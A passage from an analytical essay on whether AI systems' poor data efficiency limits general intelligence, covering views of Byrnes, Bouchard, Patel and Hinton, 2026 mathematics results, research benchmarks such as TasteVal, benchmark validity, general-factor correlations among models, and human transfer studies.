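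Byrnes also objects to the popular practice of shrinking the gap by counting only a system's contact with the real world and leaving out its imagined practice. AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have imagined the rest, Byrnes would still want to know about the 40 million. A person playing chess in their head is mostly not taking in anything else, so imagined games use up part of a human lifetime just as real ones do. This objection is reasonable for comparing machines with people, but an engineer with little real data and plenty of computing power can ignore it.

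### AlphaStar and the moving target

Yarrow Bouchard goes further than Byrnes and treats fast learning as part of what general intelligence means. Bouchard's main example is DeepMind's AlphaStar. DeepMind could not get AlphaStar to learn StarCraft II from scratch because the game was too complex, so AlphaStar first imitated a large collection of human games that the game's publisher supplied. It then played against itself for what Bouchard counts as 60,000 years and reached Grandmaster level, the top tier of players.

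Bouchard deliberately overestimates the human's playing time, assuming that a professional reaches that status at 35 after playing StarCraft for 16 hours a day since birth. That comes to about 23 years of play, and 60,000 ÷ 23 is a little over 2,600, which Bouchard rounds down to "more than 2,500". The calculation also favours the machine by leaving out the human games that AlphaStar imitated.

Other reasonable inputs give ratios that differ by a factor of over 100 for the same program and game. With Knoche's lower count of AlphaStar's practice, the ratio falls below 600. But Knoche also thinks a person can become competitive in well under a year of play, and combining that with Bouchard's figure of 60,000 years for AlphaStar's practice gives a ratio above 60,000.

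Bouchard's more interesting point is that skill at StarCraft includes the ability to adjust, because players keep inventing strategies. This point doesn't depend on the ratio. Each region has only 200 Grandmasters, and some leading players have guessed that AlphaStar's win rate stopped rising because the same people played it repeatedly and worked out how to beat it. Bouchard expects a machine like AlphaStar to have the advantage in a best-of-five match played in one sitting, but a human professional to have it in a best-of-100 match spread over a month. The evidence is anecdotal and the longer match is hypothetical, but the prediction is plausible because the public quickly found ways to beat OpenAI Five at Dota 2.

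From this Bouchard concludes that a large stock of slowly learned skills would not amount to general intelligence. Bouchard also argues that more scale won't help, partly because some skills leave almost no data behind and partly because electricity is limited. He cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that scaling up reinforcement learning for language models by as much again as developers already have would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. Poor data efficiency thus leads directly to an energy problem, assuming that training methods stay as wasteful as they were.

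Later results have weakened Bouchard's last argument. In late 2025 Bouchard could ask why language models, after training on nearly everything written, had not produced one correct and original idea in any scientific or academic field, and took this as a sign that they generalised too poorly for research. Within a year, AI systems had settled hundreds of important open questions in mathematics and theoretical computer science. No one had shown that these systems learn as efficiently as people, so the results cast doubt on the claim that original research requires fast learning. They do less to weaken the argument about skills for which there is little data, because mathematics has an unusual amount of written material and many answers that a computer can check.

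### One gap and several distances

Bouchard puts the chance of artificial general intelligence by the end of 2032 at less than 1 in 1,000, and perhaps less than 1 in 10,000, because nobody knows how to supply what is missing. Byrnes agrees that something is missing, but thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough even to train the right algorithm from scratch. He sees no contradiction between the two positions, and strictly speaking there is none, because an algorithm can be hard to find even if it needs little computing power.

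Byrnes has also explained that his low estimate of the computing a better algorithm would need comes mainly from a guess at how much computing the brain does, with data efficiency playing a minor part. The data gap does give him a reason to expect such an algorithm.

Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

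Mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Toby Ord has pointed out that there is very little evidence of AI systems asking powerful questions or opening new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

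He then argues that such abilities are worth even more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, so settling many conjectures gives them only part of what they want. An AI laboratory mostly wants training to work better, and a trick that works is useful even if nobody can explain it. Patel adds that learning methods tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating images. Narrow skill at AI research could therefore produce broad gains in ability.

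None of this requires the data gap to have closed, and eleven days later Patel made clear that he did not think it had. He still held that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. His example was that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job. He said one of the key differences between people and current AI is that people can quickly master an unfamiliar video game. As stated, this is too sweeping, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed slightly fewer moves than people to win a level of Zelda. He also suggested that automated researchers could use speed at learning new games as one of the scores they try to improve.

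The laboratories planned to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve the problem of data efficiency. In June, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he asked whether systems without human-level efficiency could do that, but put off answering. By November he thought they probably could.

His estimate of the time left therefore shrank by years while his view of the gap stayed much the same, which is hard to explain if the gap measures distance. Bouchard's ratio has a similar problem, because the conclusion would be the same whether the ratio were 600 or 60,000. The forecasts depend on how hard the missing method is to find and on who or what will be looking for it, and a count of games or exercises contains no information about either. Such a count is more useful for predicting that today's systems will struggle with work that leaves few records and keeps presenting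 unfamiliar problems. Partly on these grounds, Patel was willing to bet in June that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than it was then.

The gap may still slow the research meant to close it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that when AI first matches people at AI research, it will rely heavily on the large amount of human writing about transformers. A new technique has no textbooks, blog posts or published code, so an AI that needs a lot of material to understand anything deeply may fall behind human researchers once it discovers one. Forethought expects data shortages to slow the acceleration of AI progress but not prevent it. If Sutskever and Byrnes are right that the missing method differs a good deal from current ones, the slowdown could be considerable.

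## The view that inefficiency is a cost and not a lack of ability

Patel thinks the data gap is real and worth closing, but he also explains how far developers can get without closing it. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he imagines a person with a learning disability who has to read every public code repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train this person, who would reach retirement age with most of the code still unread and, even after finishing, could work on only one project at a time. A developer can use gigawatts of power to train a model on the same code in parallel, and then run as many copies of the model as the hardware allows.

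Someone who takes this view can accept nearly everything Sutskever, Byrnes and Patel say about how badly models learn, and deny only that it limits what a model can eventually do. By analogy, an aircraft can fly even though it uses far more energy than a bird.

### Why waste costs less in software

To judge the cost of training, we have to divide it by the amount of work the training makes possible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that educating someone for a profession costs $200,000 and they work in it for 40 years, so their education costs $5,000 per year of work. A model that costs $10 billion to train and becomes obsolete after a year costs 50,000 times as much to train as the person did to educate. But if its copies do the work of 2 million people during that year, its training also costs $5,000 per year of one person's work. If they do the work of only 2,000 people, that figure rises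 to $5 million, which no employer would pay.

Knoche concludes that AI could automate jobs quickly even if it remained 100 times less data-efficient than people indefinitely, because running another copy of a trained model takes only computing power. On his account, people's better data efficiency protects a job only if automating the work, including collecting the data, would cost more than the wages it would save. The work must also keep changing faster than developers can retrain a model or a model can adapt from material in its prompt.

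This economic argument explains why a company might be willing to sell the services of a very inefficient learner, but it doesn't show that such a learner can acquire every ability if someone pays enough.

### Many experiences and few connections

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 and helped to develop the methods behind today's neural networks, said in an interview with StarTalk (2026) that brains and language models are solving "slightly different problems". A brain has about 100 trillion connections and lives for 2 or 3 billion seconds, so it has about 40,000 connections for every second of experience. A large language model has about a trillion connections and thousands of times more experience than a person. The largest openly documented training text that Knoche lists has about 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 40 for each connection in a model of that size.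 A token and a second are different units, but the brain has so many more connections than seconds, and the model so many more tokens than connections, that the choice of unit hardly matters.

The brain therefore has to learn as much as possible from each experience, while the model has to fit a huge amount of experience into a limited number of connections. Developers train models with backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust every connection at once to make the output slightly less wrong. Hinton considers it extremely good at packing knowledge into few connections, and suspects that the brain uses something else. If so, models need so much data partly because of the problem that engineers chose to solve. Even so, a network as large as the brain might not learn as fast as the brain does.

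Digital networks can also share what they learn. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023) describes thousands of identical copies of a model, each given a different dataset. Each copy computes how its own data would change its weights, and every copy then applies the average of these changes, so the copies remain identical and each learns from all the datasets. People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so a teacher has to produce words and actions for the pupil to imitate, which takes years. Hinton concludes that digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge. MIT Sloan reports his estimate that models hold a thousand times as much knowledge as a person.

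Sharing what they learn saves copies of a model more time than data, because a thousand copies that each study for an hour still use a thousand hours of material. Hinton also told the same outlet that when one model learns anything, "all the others know it." That is too strong for the products people use, since what a model picks up in one conversation stays there unless developers train on it. Chollet would also describe a large store of knowledge as bought skill.

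Hinton also thought, according to Fortune (2023), that models such as GPT-4 could learn new things very quickly once researchers had trained them properly, much as a physicist takes in new experimental findings faster than a school student does. On this view, the initial training is the resource-intensive part.

### Laboratories had little reason to save data

Developers usually bought or collected new text because it was cheap, even where reusing old text would have worked. Knoche notes that training a model on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training it on the same total amount of new text.

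Two experiments that he describes suggest that larger savings were possible. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on artificial patterns in which a hidden rule changes the cells of a grid, so the model had to infer the rule to predict what came next. About 160 million tokens of these patterns prepared it for ordinary language training better than 1.6 billion tokens of web text did. Yang and colleagues (2025) found pairs of related documents in a fixed collection, trained a model to write one from the other, and used it to generate new documents on the same themes. Adding these to the training text produced up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much real text did.

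These results support the claim that laboratories could have trained their models on less text. But they suggest a reduction of perhaps 4 to 20 times at best, while a 40-trillion-token training text is about 400,000 times the hundred million words that a child hears by age twelve. Text was cheap, which explains why laboratories rarely looked for a more efficient method, but this doesn't show whether they would have found one that closed most of the gap.

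### What wasteful training produced in mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to test whether an inefficient learner can still be original, because outsiders can check the results. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a rescaled grid does slightly better, with the number of pairs growing like n raised to a power just above 1. That power falls towards 1 as n increases, and he conjectured that the same is true of every arrangement.

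In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. The model replaced the number system behind Erdős's grid with more complicated ones from algebraic number theory, which have richer symmetries. Specialists in that field knew these tools well but were surprised that they settled a question about points on a plane. The number theorist Arul Shankar said the result showed that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out.

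OpenAI says it used a general-purpose reasoning model that it had neither trained specifically for mathematics nor aimed at this problem, and Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* also describes a language model trained for general reasoning. This matters because Sutskever's over-practised student should be bad at making such a connection between distant subjects. The model may have found the connection more easily because it had read so much, whereas few people know both fields deeply. If so, the wasteful training was more than an expense, because it supplied more knowledge than anyone could acquire in a lifetime.

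In a later and larger result, Anthropic reports that its model Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, but a community of mathematicians had been working since 2024 on a version that a computer could check. Claude wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language for such proofs, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

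On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day, using several proof-checking programs, that every step was valid. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

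The proof is also wasteful. It is 17 million lines long, which Williams thinks is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. Its length makes it hard to learn from but doesn't affect whether it is correct.

None of these proofs shows how much new experience such a model needs when it meets an unfamiliar problem.

### Expensive education, economical research

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured something close to that in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight AI research problems from scratch so that no solutions existed online. The subjects included selecting text for pretraining and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test described an experiment but wrote no code for it. A separate coding agent ran the experiment on a single data-centre chip and reported the results, and the model then decided what to try next. A run ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours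 of elapsed time.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts with recent experience at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each problem, with the same coding agent and budget, after 4 to 16 paid hours of reading about the field. The comparison used only the best human attempt at each problem. If that attempt used all 40 hours and a model reached the same score in 20, the model got a "compute multiplier" of 2. If the model ended with the lower score, they calculated the multiplier in reverse, from how early the expert had passed the model's score.

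Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, equivalent to matching the best expert in about 17 of the 40 hours. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results differed greatly between problems. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of the expert's salary.

Chip time counts as experience in this test, because the researcher learns about the problem by running experiments. A model whose training was extremely inefficient therefore needed less new experience than the best of a small group of experts. This fits Hinton's comparison with the trained physicist, and it is evidence against assuming that a system that needed vast amounts of data in training will also need vast amounts for later tasks.

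However, the multiplier leaves out a great deal of thinking, because it counts neither pretraining nor the text the model generates between experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it often wrote down numerical predictions and reasons for stopping an experiment early. Its estimated efficiency rose by 38% and the cost by 53%, but the efficiency estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no gain.

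Efficiency also improved much faster than ability within the test. Since December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final scores, relative to the experts' and regardless of compute, have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up. One likely reason is that progress slows towards the end of a run, so a slightly better choice of experiments can save many hours without producing a much better result. Looking only at the multiplier would lead someone to greatly overestimate how fast the models' best work was improving.

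The problems were also easier to learn from than most research, because each had a reliable score, usually available in under ten minutes. For four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and gave the model only a general description of the task. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. The experts didn't try this harder version, so their efficiency might have fallen on it too.

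The models also invented little. A model classified 540 submissions by novelty, and none contained a structural component that was absent from existing research. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the result is better explained by what people attempt in 40 hours than by a weakness peculiar to machines.

Finally, Jaffe and Sherburn gave every researcher a problem, whereas a working scientist has to choose one. Anthropic tests part of that skill with TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time. Fable 5, another Anthropic model, reached 60% when it reasoned for as long as it could, compared with 50% for guessing.

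### Where money has not bought the skill

Robotics is harder to explain on this view, because millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough. *The data black hole at the center of AI* values the potential industry at more than ten trillion dollars, so if inefficiency were only an expense, we would expect someone to have paid it.

A defender can answer that robots have had very little data by the standards of language models. Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, 40 trillion tokens would take about 20 billion hours, which is thousands of times the robots' experience. So robots may never have had the inefficient training that worked for language models. But people wrote the text on the internet for their own reasons, and laboratories collected it afterwards. No one has a similar collection of 20 billion hours of robot demonstrations.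 Producing one would take 10 million operators a full year and, at an assumed $10 an hour, cost $200 billion, with no guarantee of success. In practice, a cost that high is hard to distinguish from an inability, unless simulators become good enough to replace most of the demonstrations.

The evidence from driving is more mixed. Knoche reports that Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and that Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion with its supervised system. Patel says the companies have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times more data than a teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of physical experience. At an assumed 30 miles an hour, Tesla's total is about 330 million hours, or nearly 4,000 times the waking life of a 16-year-old, which fits his estimate. Waymo's is about 7 million hours, or only about 75 times that waking life. These totals don't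 measure how much data the systems needed, because a company doesn't have to train on every mile, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

Knoche attributes the inefficiency to the small computer in the car. Tesla's current one has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion compressed weights. Companies typically run large language models on machines with about 70 times as much memory, and the brain has more than a thousand times as many connections as the car's network could have weights. Larger networks generally need less data to reach the same performance, so a company that can't enlarge its network has to train it on more miles of driving. Knoche adds that a lack of imagination can't be the problem, because both companies already train their systems inside learned simulations of the road.

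Patel has an objection to explanations of this kind. It relies on a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted to language models:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of data, and the other letters are constants. Making the network infinitely large removes only the middle term. Patel calculates that this would reduce the data needed to reach the same error by a factor of about 10, which is far too little to explain the human advantage.

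That figure assumes that developers have balanced size and data to get the most from a fixed amount of computing. A car's network is much smaller than that balance requires, so its middle term could be far larger than its last one. If it were three times as large, removing it would let the last term grow fourfold without increasing the total error. With β at 0.28, as Hoffmann and colleagues found for text, the network would then need about 140 times less data. Whether driving follows a similar formula is unknown, but Patel's limit of 10 doesn't rule out Knoche's explanation for cars.

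Driving also partly supports the view that inefficiency is a cost and not a lack of ability. Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver, and the company can copy what it learned from 200 million miles of driving into every new car, whereas each teenager has to learn from scratch.

Copying helps much less with learning on the job. The cost of training can be shared only when many people want the same skill, but much of what makes an employee useful concerns one employer, such as which client needs careful handling or why last year's system failed. A model can pick up some of this from its prompt, and Knoche notes that it will follow a software project's local conventions within a session. He expects that lasting learning from experience, which models still lack, will take more computing for each interaction.

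In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation makes the more general objection that reasoning models can automate a domain if their training covered enough of the relevant knowledge and if answers can be checked exactly. It infers that a model's ability to reason depends on what it knows about the subject, while human reasoning is "not bound by domain knowledge". Since collecting knowledge and building automatic checks costs money, the foundation expects AI to spread first to the areas where that investment pays off.

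The contrast with people is overstated. Few people could reason about algebraic number theory without years of study, and the players in the experiment by Dubey and colleagues became much slower once they could no longer use what they knew about keys and ladders. But the part about machines fits the 2026 evidence well. Mathematics has a huge literature and exact checking. TasteVal offered a reliable score, and the models apparently performed worse without it. Their performance didn't collapse, partly because they built their own tests.

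### Whether generality needs efficient learning

Whether inefficiency counts as a lack of ability depends partly on how general intelligence is defined. *ARC-AGI-3* defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can", so a system that learns less efficiently than a human doesn't qualify, whatever it achieves. If general intelligence instead means competence across a broad range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, human-like data efficiency doesn't seem necessary for a large part of that range. Systems that learned very inefficiently have produced original mathematics and have designed experiments more economically than experts.

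Efficient learning is more likely to be necessary where developers can't prepare a model in advance. Programming and mathematics suit inefficient learners because computers can generate and check endless practice, and because millions of users share the cost. Handling unfamiliar objects suits them less because practice happens at the speed of the physical world. In a job full of private and changing details, even unlimited money can't buy the data, because most of it doesn't exist until the work begins. It is unclear whether experimental science favours efficient learners. A biologist may wait weeks for one result, which makes it especially valuable to learn from few experiments, but also takes away the quick scores that the models in TasteVal relied on.

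## The view that no single narrow task can show generality

If a machine learned StarCraft II as quickly as a person does, Bouchard's ratio would fall to 1 from more than 2,500. People who hold the fourth view would not take this as evidence that general intelligence was closer, because the machine might be unable to learn anything else. They also would not take a large ratio as evidence that it was far off, since a system that learns one game slowly may do well at many other things.

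People who hold this view object to treating success on a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence, a mistake the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy. Mitchell (2021) explains in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that Dreyfus was criticising the idea that AI research moves along a continuum towards true AI, so that any improvement in a program, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell lists the first-step fallacy first among four that have made AI researchers overconfident. People hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM called its Watson system a first step into a new era of computing, and GPT-3, an early large language model, was called a "step toward general intelligence".

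The monkey analogy is persuasive because we already know that climbing trees doesn't lead to the moon. In AI, people usually find out only afterwards whether a system was a step towards general intelligence. GPT-3's successors write software and prove theorems, so the claim that GPT-3 was such a step is now better supported than the same claim about Deep Blue. People could not have seen this difference in the two systems' scores and had to look at how the systems worked. GPT-3 learned to predict text on every subject, while Deep Blue searched through chess positions. Dreyfus's argument therefore supports only the conclusion that success on one task is weak evidence of general progress unless there is some reason to expect the same method to work elsewhere.

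The second fallacy Mitchell describes is the assumption that whatever people find hard must require a lot of intelligence from a machine. People find chess and advanced mathematics difficult, but walk down a crowded pavement without thinking about it. For machines, the reverse has often been true. The mathematical proofs AI produced in 2026 are impressive, but on this argument their difficulty for people is a poor guide to how close AI developers are to a machine that can do everything else.

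### Many tasks can still be too few

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that testing a system on a collection of tasks doesn't show generality either. The title refers to a children's book in which Grover, a Sesame Street character, visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

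They compare the museum with two well-known benchmarks. ImageNet is a huge set of labelled photographs, about 45% of them from the United States and only about 1% from China. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a set of language tasks. Its designers started with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues and dropped many for practical reasons such as licensing. Every remaining task was to label one sentence or a pair of sentences. Yet when a Microsoft model passed the human score on GLUE's successor in January 2021, the company called this an important milestone toward general AI.

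Raji and colleagues address claims to general vision or general language ability, not artificial general intelligence. But if a fixed set of tasks can't establish those abilities, it can hardly establish general intelligence. They would rather have tests for specific, well-described jobs, audits, and careful study of a system's errors, and they don't think adding more tasks to a benchmark would help.

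Taken literally, this argument is too strong, because every exam is finite and the argument would rule them all out as evidence of broader ability. A driving test covers only a few roads, but the result is still some evidence of how a person will drive on others. This is because the examiner chooses roads that resemble the others, and a person who can handle one junction can usually handle the next. Neither condition is guaranteed when a machine takes the test, and researchers have studied both.

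### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what people say it measures. The idea comes from testing traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides it into several narrower questions. Content validity is whether the test covers all the important parts of the ability. Predictive validity is whether the score predicts later performance. Convergent and discriminant validity are whether the score agrees with other tests of the same ability, and agrees less with tests of different ones.

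The 386-fold ratio on the game Zelda is too narrow to measure general intelligence, because it covers one kind of learning in one small game. It might still predict general intelligence, since a test can predict an ability well while leaving out most of it. Chollet wanted benchmarks to show this kind of predictive value through a statistical link with success on real tasks.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when they compared results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

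One example Bean and colleagues give is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that its designers presented as a way to test reasoning. They think it is a generally valid test of school mathematics. But solving the problems also takes reading and arithmetic, so a wrong answer doesn't show which of the three skills the model failed at. Models also do noticeably worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions were in their training data. Bean and colleagues also point out that the AIME, a mathematics competition, uses numbers that are easy to work with because it doesn't allow calculators, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle more difficult numbers.

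Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check how well the tests agreed. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are different abilities, a reasoning benchmark should rank models more like other reasoning benchmarks do than like knowledge benchmarks do, but often this wasn't the case. In a subset of the benchmarks, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. In one item from BBQ, a test of social bias, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym and has to answer which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model can get this wrong through prejudice or through bad reasoning, and rankings on BBQ's accuracy score matched those on reasoning benchmarks more closely than those on other bias benchmarks.

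These results look bad for the tests, but they are also roughly what we would expect if one general ability lay behind most of the scores. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for this. Such an ability would be a problem for the fourth view, because even a narrow test would then provide some evidence of it.

### Scores that rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* gives the average correlation across a wide range of tests as about 0.45 to 0.50. A single "general factor", roughly a weighted sum of all the scores, accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences between people on these tests.

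A correlation of r allows a simple prediction. If we measure both scores in standard deviations from the average, then

expected second score = r × first score

typical error = √(1 − r²)

If arithmetic and vocabulary scores correlate at 0.5, a person who is 2 standard deviations above average in arithmetic should be about 1 above average in vocabulary. The typical error in that prediction is 0.87 standard deviations, compared with 1 without the arithmetic score, so knowing the score reduces the error by only 13%. One test is therefore real but weak evidence about another, but a whole battery is much better evidence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites work in which the general factors from different batteries correlated above 0.95, so with enough tests, the choice of tests hardly matters.

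Among language models the correlations are higher. Epoch AI compared rankings on 15 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.68 means that one benchmark removes about a quarter of the uncertainty about another in a different field. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the differences among 156 models on ten benchmarks, well above the human figure. The number of factors isn't settled, though. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

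Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, much as shoe size correlates with reading ability among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age. Krakauer tried to remove this effect in a sample of 19 models and five benchmarks. One factor explained 90% of the variation, and it still explained 77% after he subtracted the trend over time, so the trend accounts for only part of the general factor.

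Krakauer also thinks the factor is weakening as developers specialise. It explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024. He accepts that the second group contains only four models, far too few to establish a trend. Scores near the maximum also leave little room for models to differ, which weakens correlations even without specialisation.

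His other evidence for specialisation is that most correlations turn negative once he subtracts the general factor, with an average of −0.24. Much of this seems to be arithmetic. When five tests have nearly equal weights in the factor, each model's leftover scores must add up to about zero, so a high score on one test has to be offset by lower scores on others. If the leftover scores are of similar size across tests, this alone gives an average correlation of −0.25. The correlations between individual pairs of tests are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively correlated after the subtraction, as were simple word problems and programming.

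Scores on some narrow tests are almost unrelated to performance on standard benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people and gave them to ten models. The combined score correlated 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but one part, in which the model chooses the missing picture in a three-by-three grid, correlated only 0.09 with that average. That part correlated 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, the second set of Chollet's puzzles, although only six models had taken both. If the pattern holds in larger samples, puzzles of this kind measure something that the usual benchmarks miss, which makes them more interesting to researchers but less useful for predicting performance on other tasks.

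All these studies correlate how well systems perform after training, not how quickly they learned. They don't show whether a system that learns one game in few moves will also learn a language from few sentences, and anyone arguing from efficiency on narrow tasks would need to know that.

### The calculator

A pocket calculator might be 10 standard deviations above the human average in arithmetic. With a correlation of 0.5 between arithmetic and vocabulary, the formula predicts that the calculator, which has no vocabulary, would score 5 standard deviations above average on vocabulary, as about one person in 3.5 million does.

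The formula fails for the calculator because psychologists measured the correlation among people. A person's arithmetic and vocabulary both depend on the same brain, and usually on the same schooling and health, so a score on one helps predict a score on the other. Engineers built the calculator for arithmetic alone, and nothing in its design connects arithmetic to words. A correlation describes how scores vary together within a particular population, and we can apply it to a new case only if we have reason to think the case belongs to that population.

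Language models also resemble each other. Krakauer points out that they learn from overlapping collections of internet text, that each new model is meant to improve on earlier ones, and that laboratories know the benchmarks and work to raise their scores on them. So if a new general-purpose language model does well in mathematics, it is reasonable to expect it to program well too. The same score from a program that only does mathematics would not justify that expectation. Some cases fall in between, because a developer can train an ordinary language model so heavily for one test that its score no longer indicates its other abilities.

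Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible explanations for why language models' scores on different benchmarks rise together. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs many unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The difference matters for narrow results because, in the contingent world, a model's success at chess puzzles would mainly show that its developer had worked on chess puzzles.

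The largest component in Epoch AI's data explained about half the variation. A second, much weaker one separated out models that were good at working as agents but worse at vision and mathematics, and the models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this had apparently not made Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI counts this as slight evidence for the contingent world. Later Claude models have done much better at mathematics, but that doesn't settle the question, because we can't tell from the outside whether the gain came from general improvement or from much more training on mathematics.

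### Practice in people

Learning one skill often helps people with similar ones, as with speaking Spanish and speaking Italian. Psychologists call this near transfer. Far transfer, between skills with little in common, has been much harder to find. Because people can do such a wide range of things, it is natural to assume that learning one of them helps with the rest. Mitchell seems to assume something like this when she says that if a machine had learned in the human sense, we would expect it to use what it learned in different contexts.

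Chess is a popular candidate for a narrow task that shows generality. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?*, combined 24 studies and found that children who had chess lessons scored about 0.34 standard deviations higher on other tests than children who had none, enough to move an average child to about the 63rd percentile. But hardly any of the studies gave the comparison group another new activity, so excitement and extra attention could explain the gain. A later randomised trial in 100 English primary schools found no effect on mathematics a year after the lessons ended.

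The results for music are similar. In *Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children* (2020), Sala and Gobet combined 54 studies of nearly 7,000 children. They found a small benefit, about 0.2 standard deviations, only in studies that neither assigned children at random nor gave the comparison group another activity. In the better-designed studies, the benefit was about zero.

*Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) reviewed 87 publications on training working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time. People who practised got better at other memory tasks, but they showed no convincing improvement in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic compared with people who had done some other kind of training. Broader improvement had seemed more likely here because so many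 tasks depend on working memory.

The calculator problem also arises among humans. People's memory and reasoning scores correlate, but raising someone's memory score through practice doesn't seem to improve their reasoning. The correlation is useful for predicting what an untrained person can do, but much less useful for predicting what happens when somebody works on one of the scores, as AI developers routinely do.

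These findings also weaken the common complaint that a program that learns chess gets no better at reading, because people mostly don't either. People can, however, learn many different things. The same person can learn chess, then the violin, then bookkeeping, even if none of these makes the next much easier. A fair test of whether a machine is as general as a person would therefore measure how many different things it can learn and whether it can use a skill in situations close to those it practised in, without requiring large gains between distant skills.

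### Definitions that count abilities

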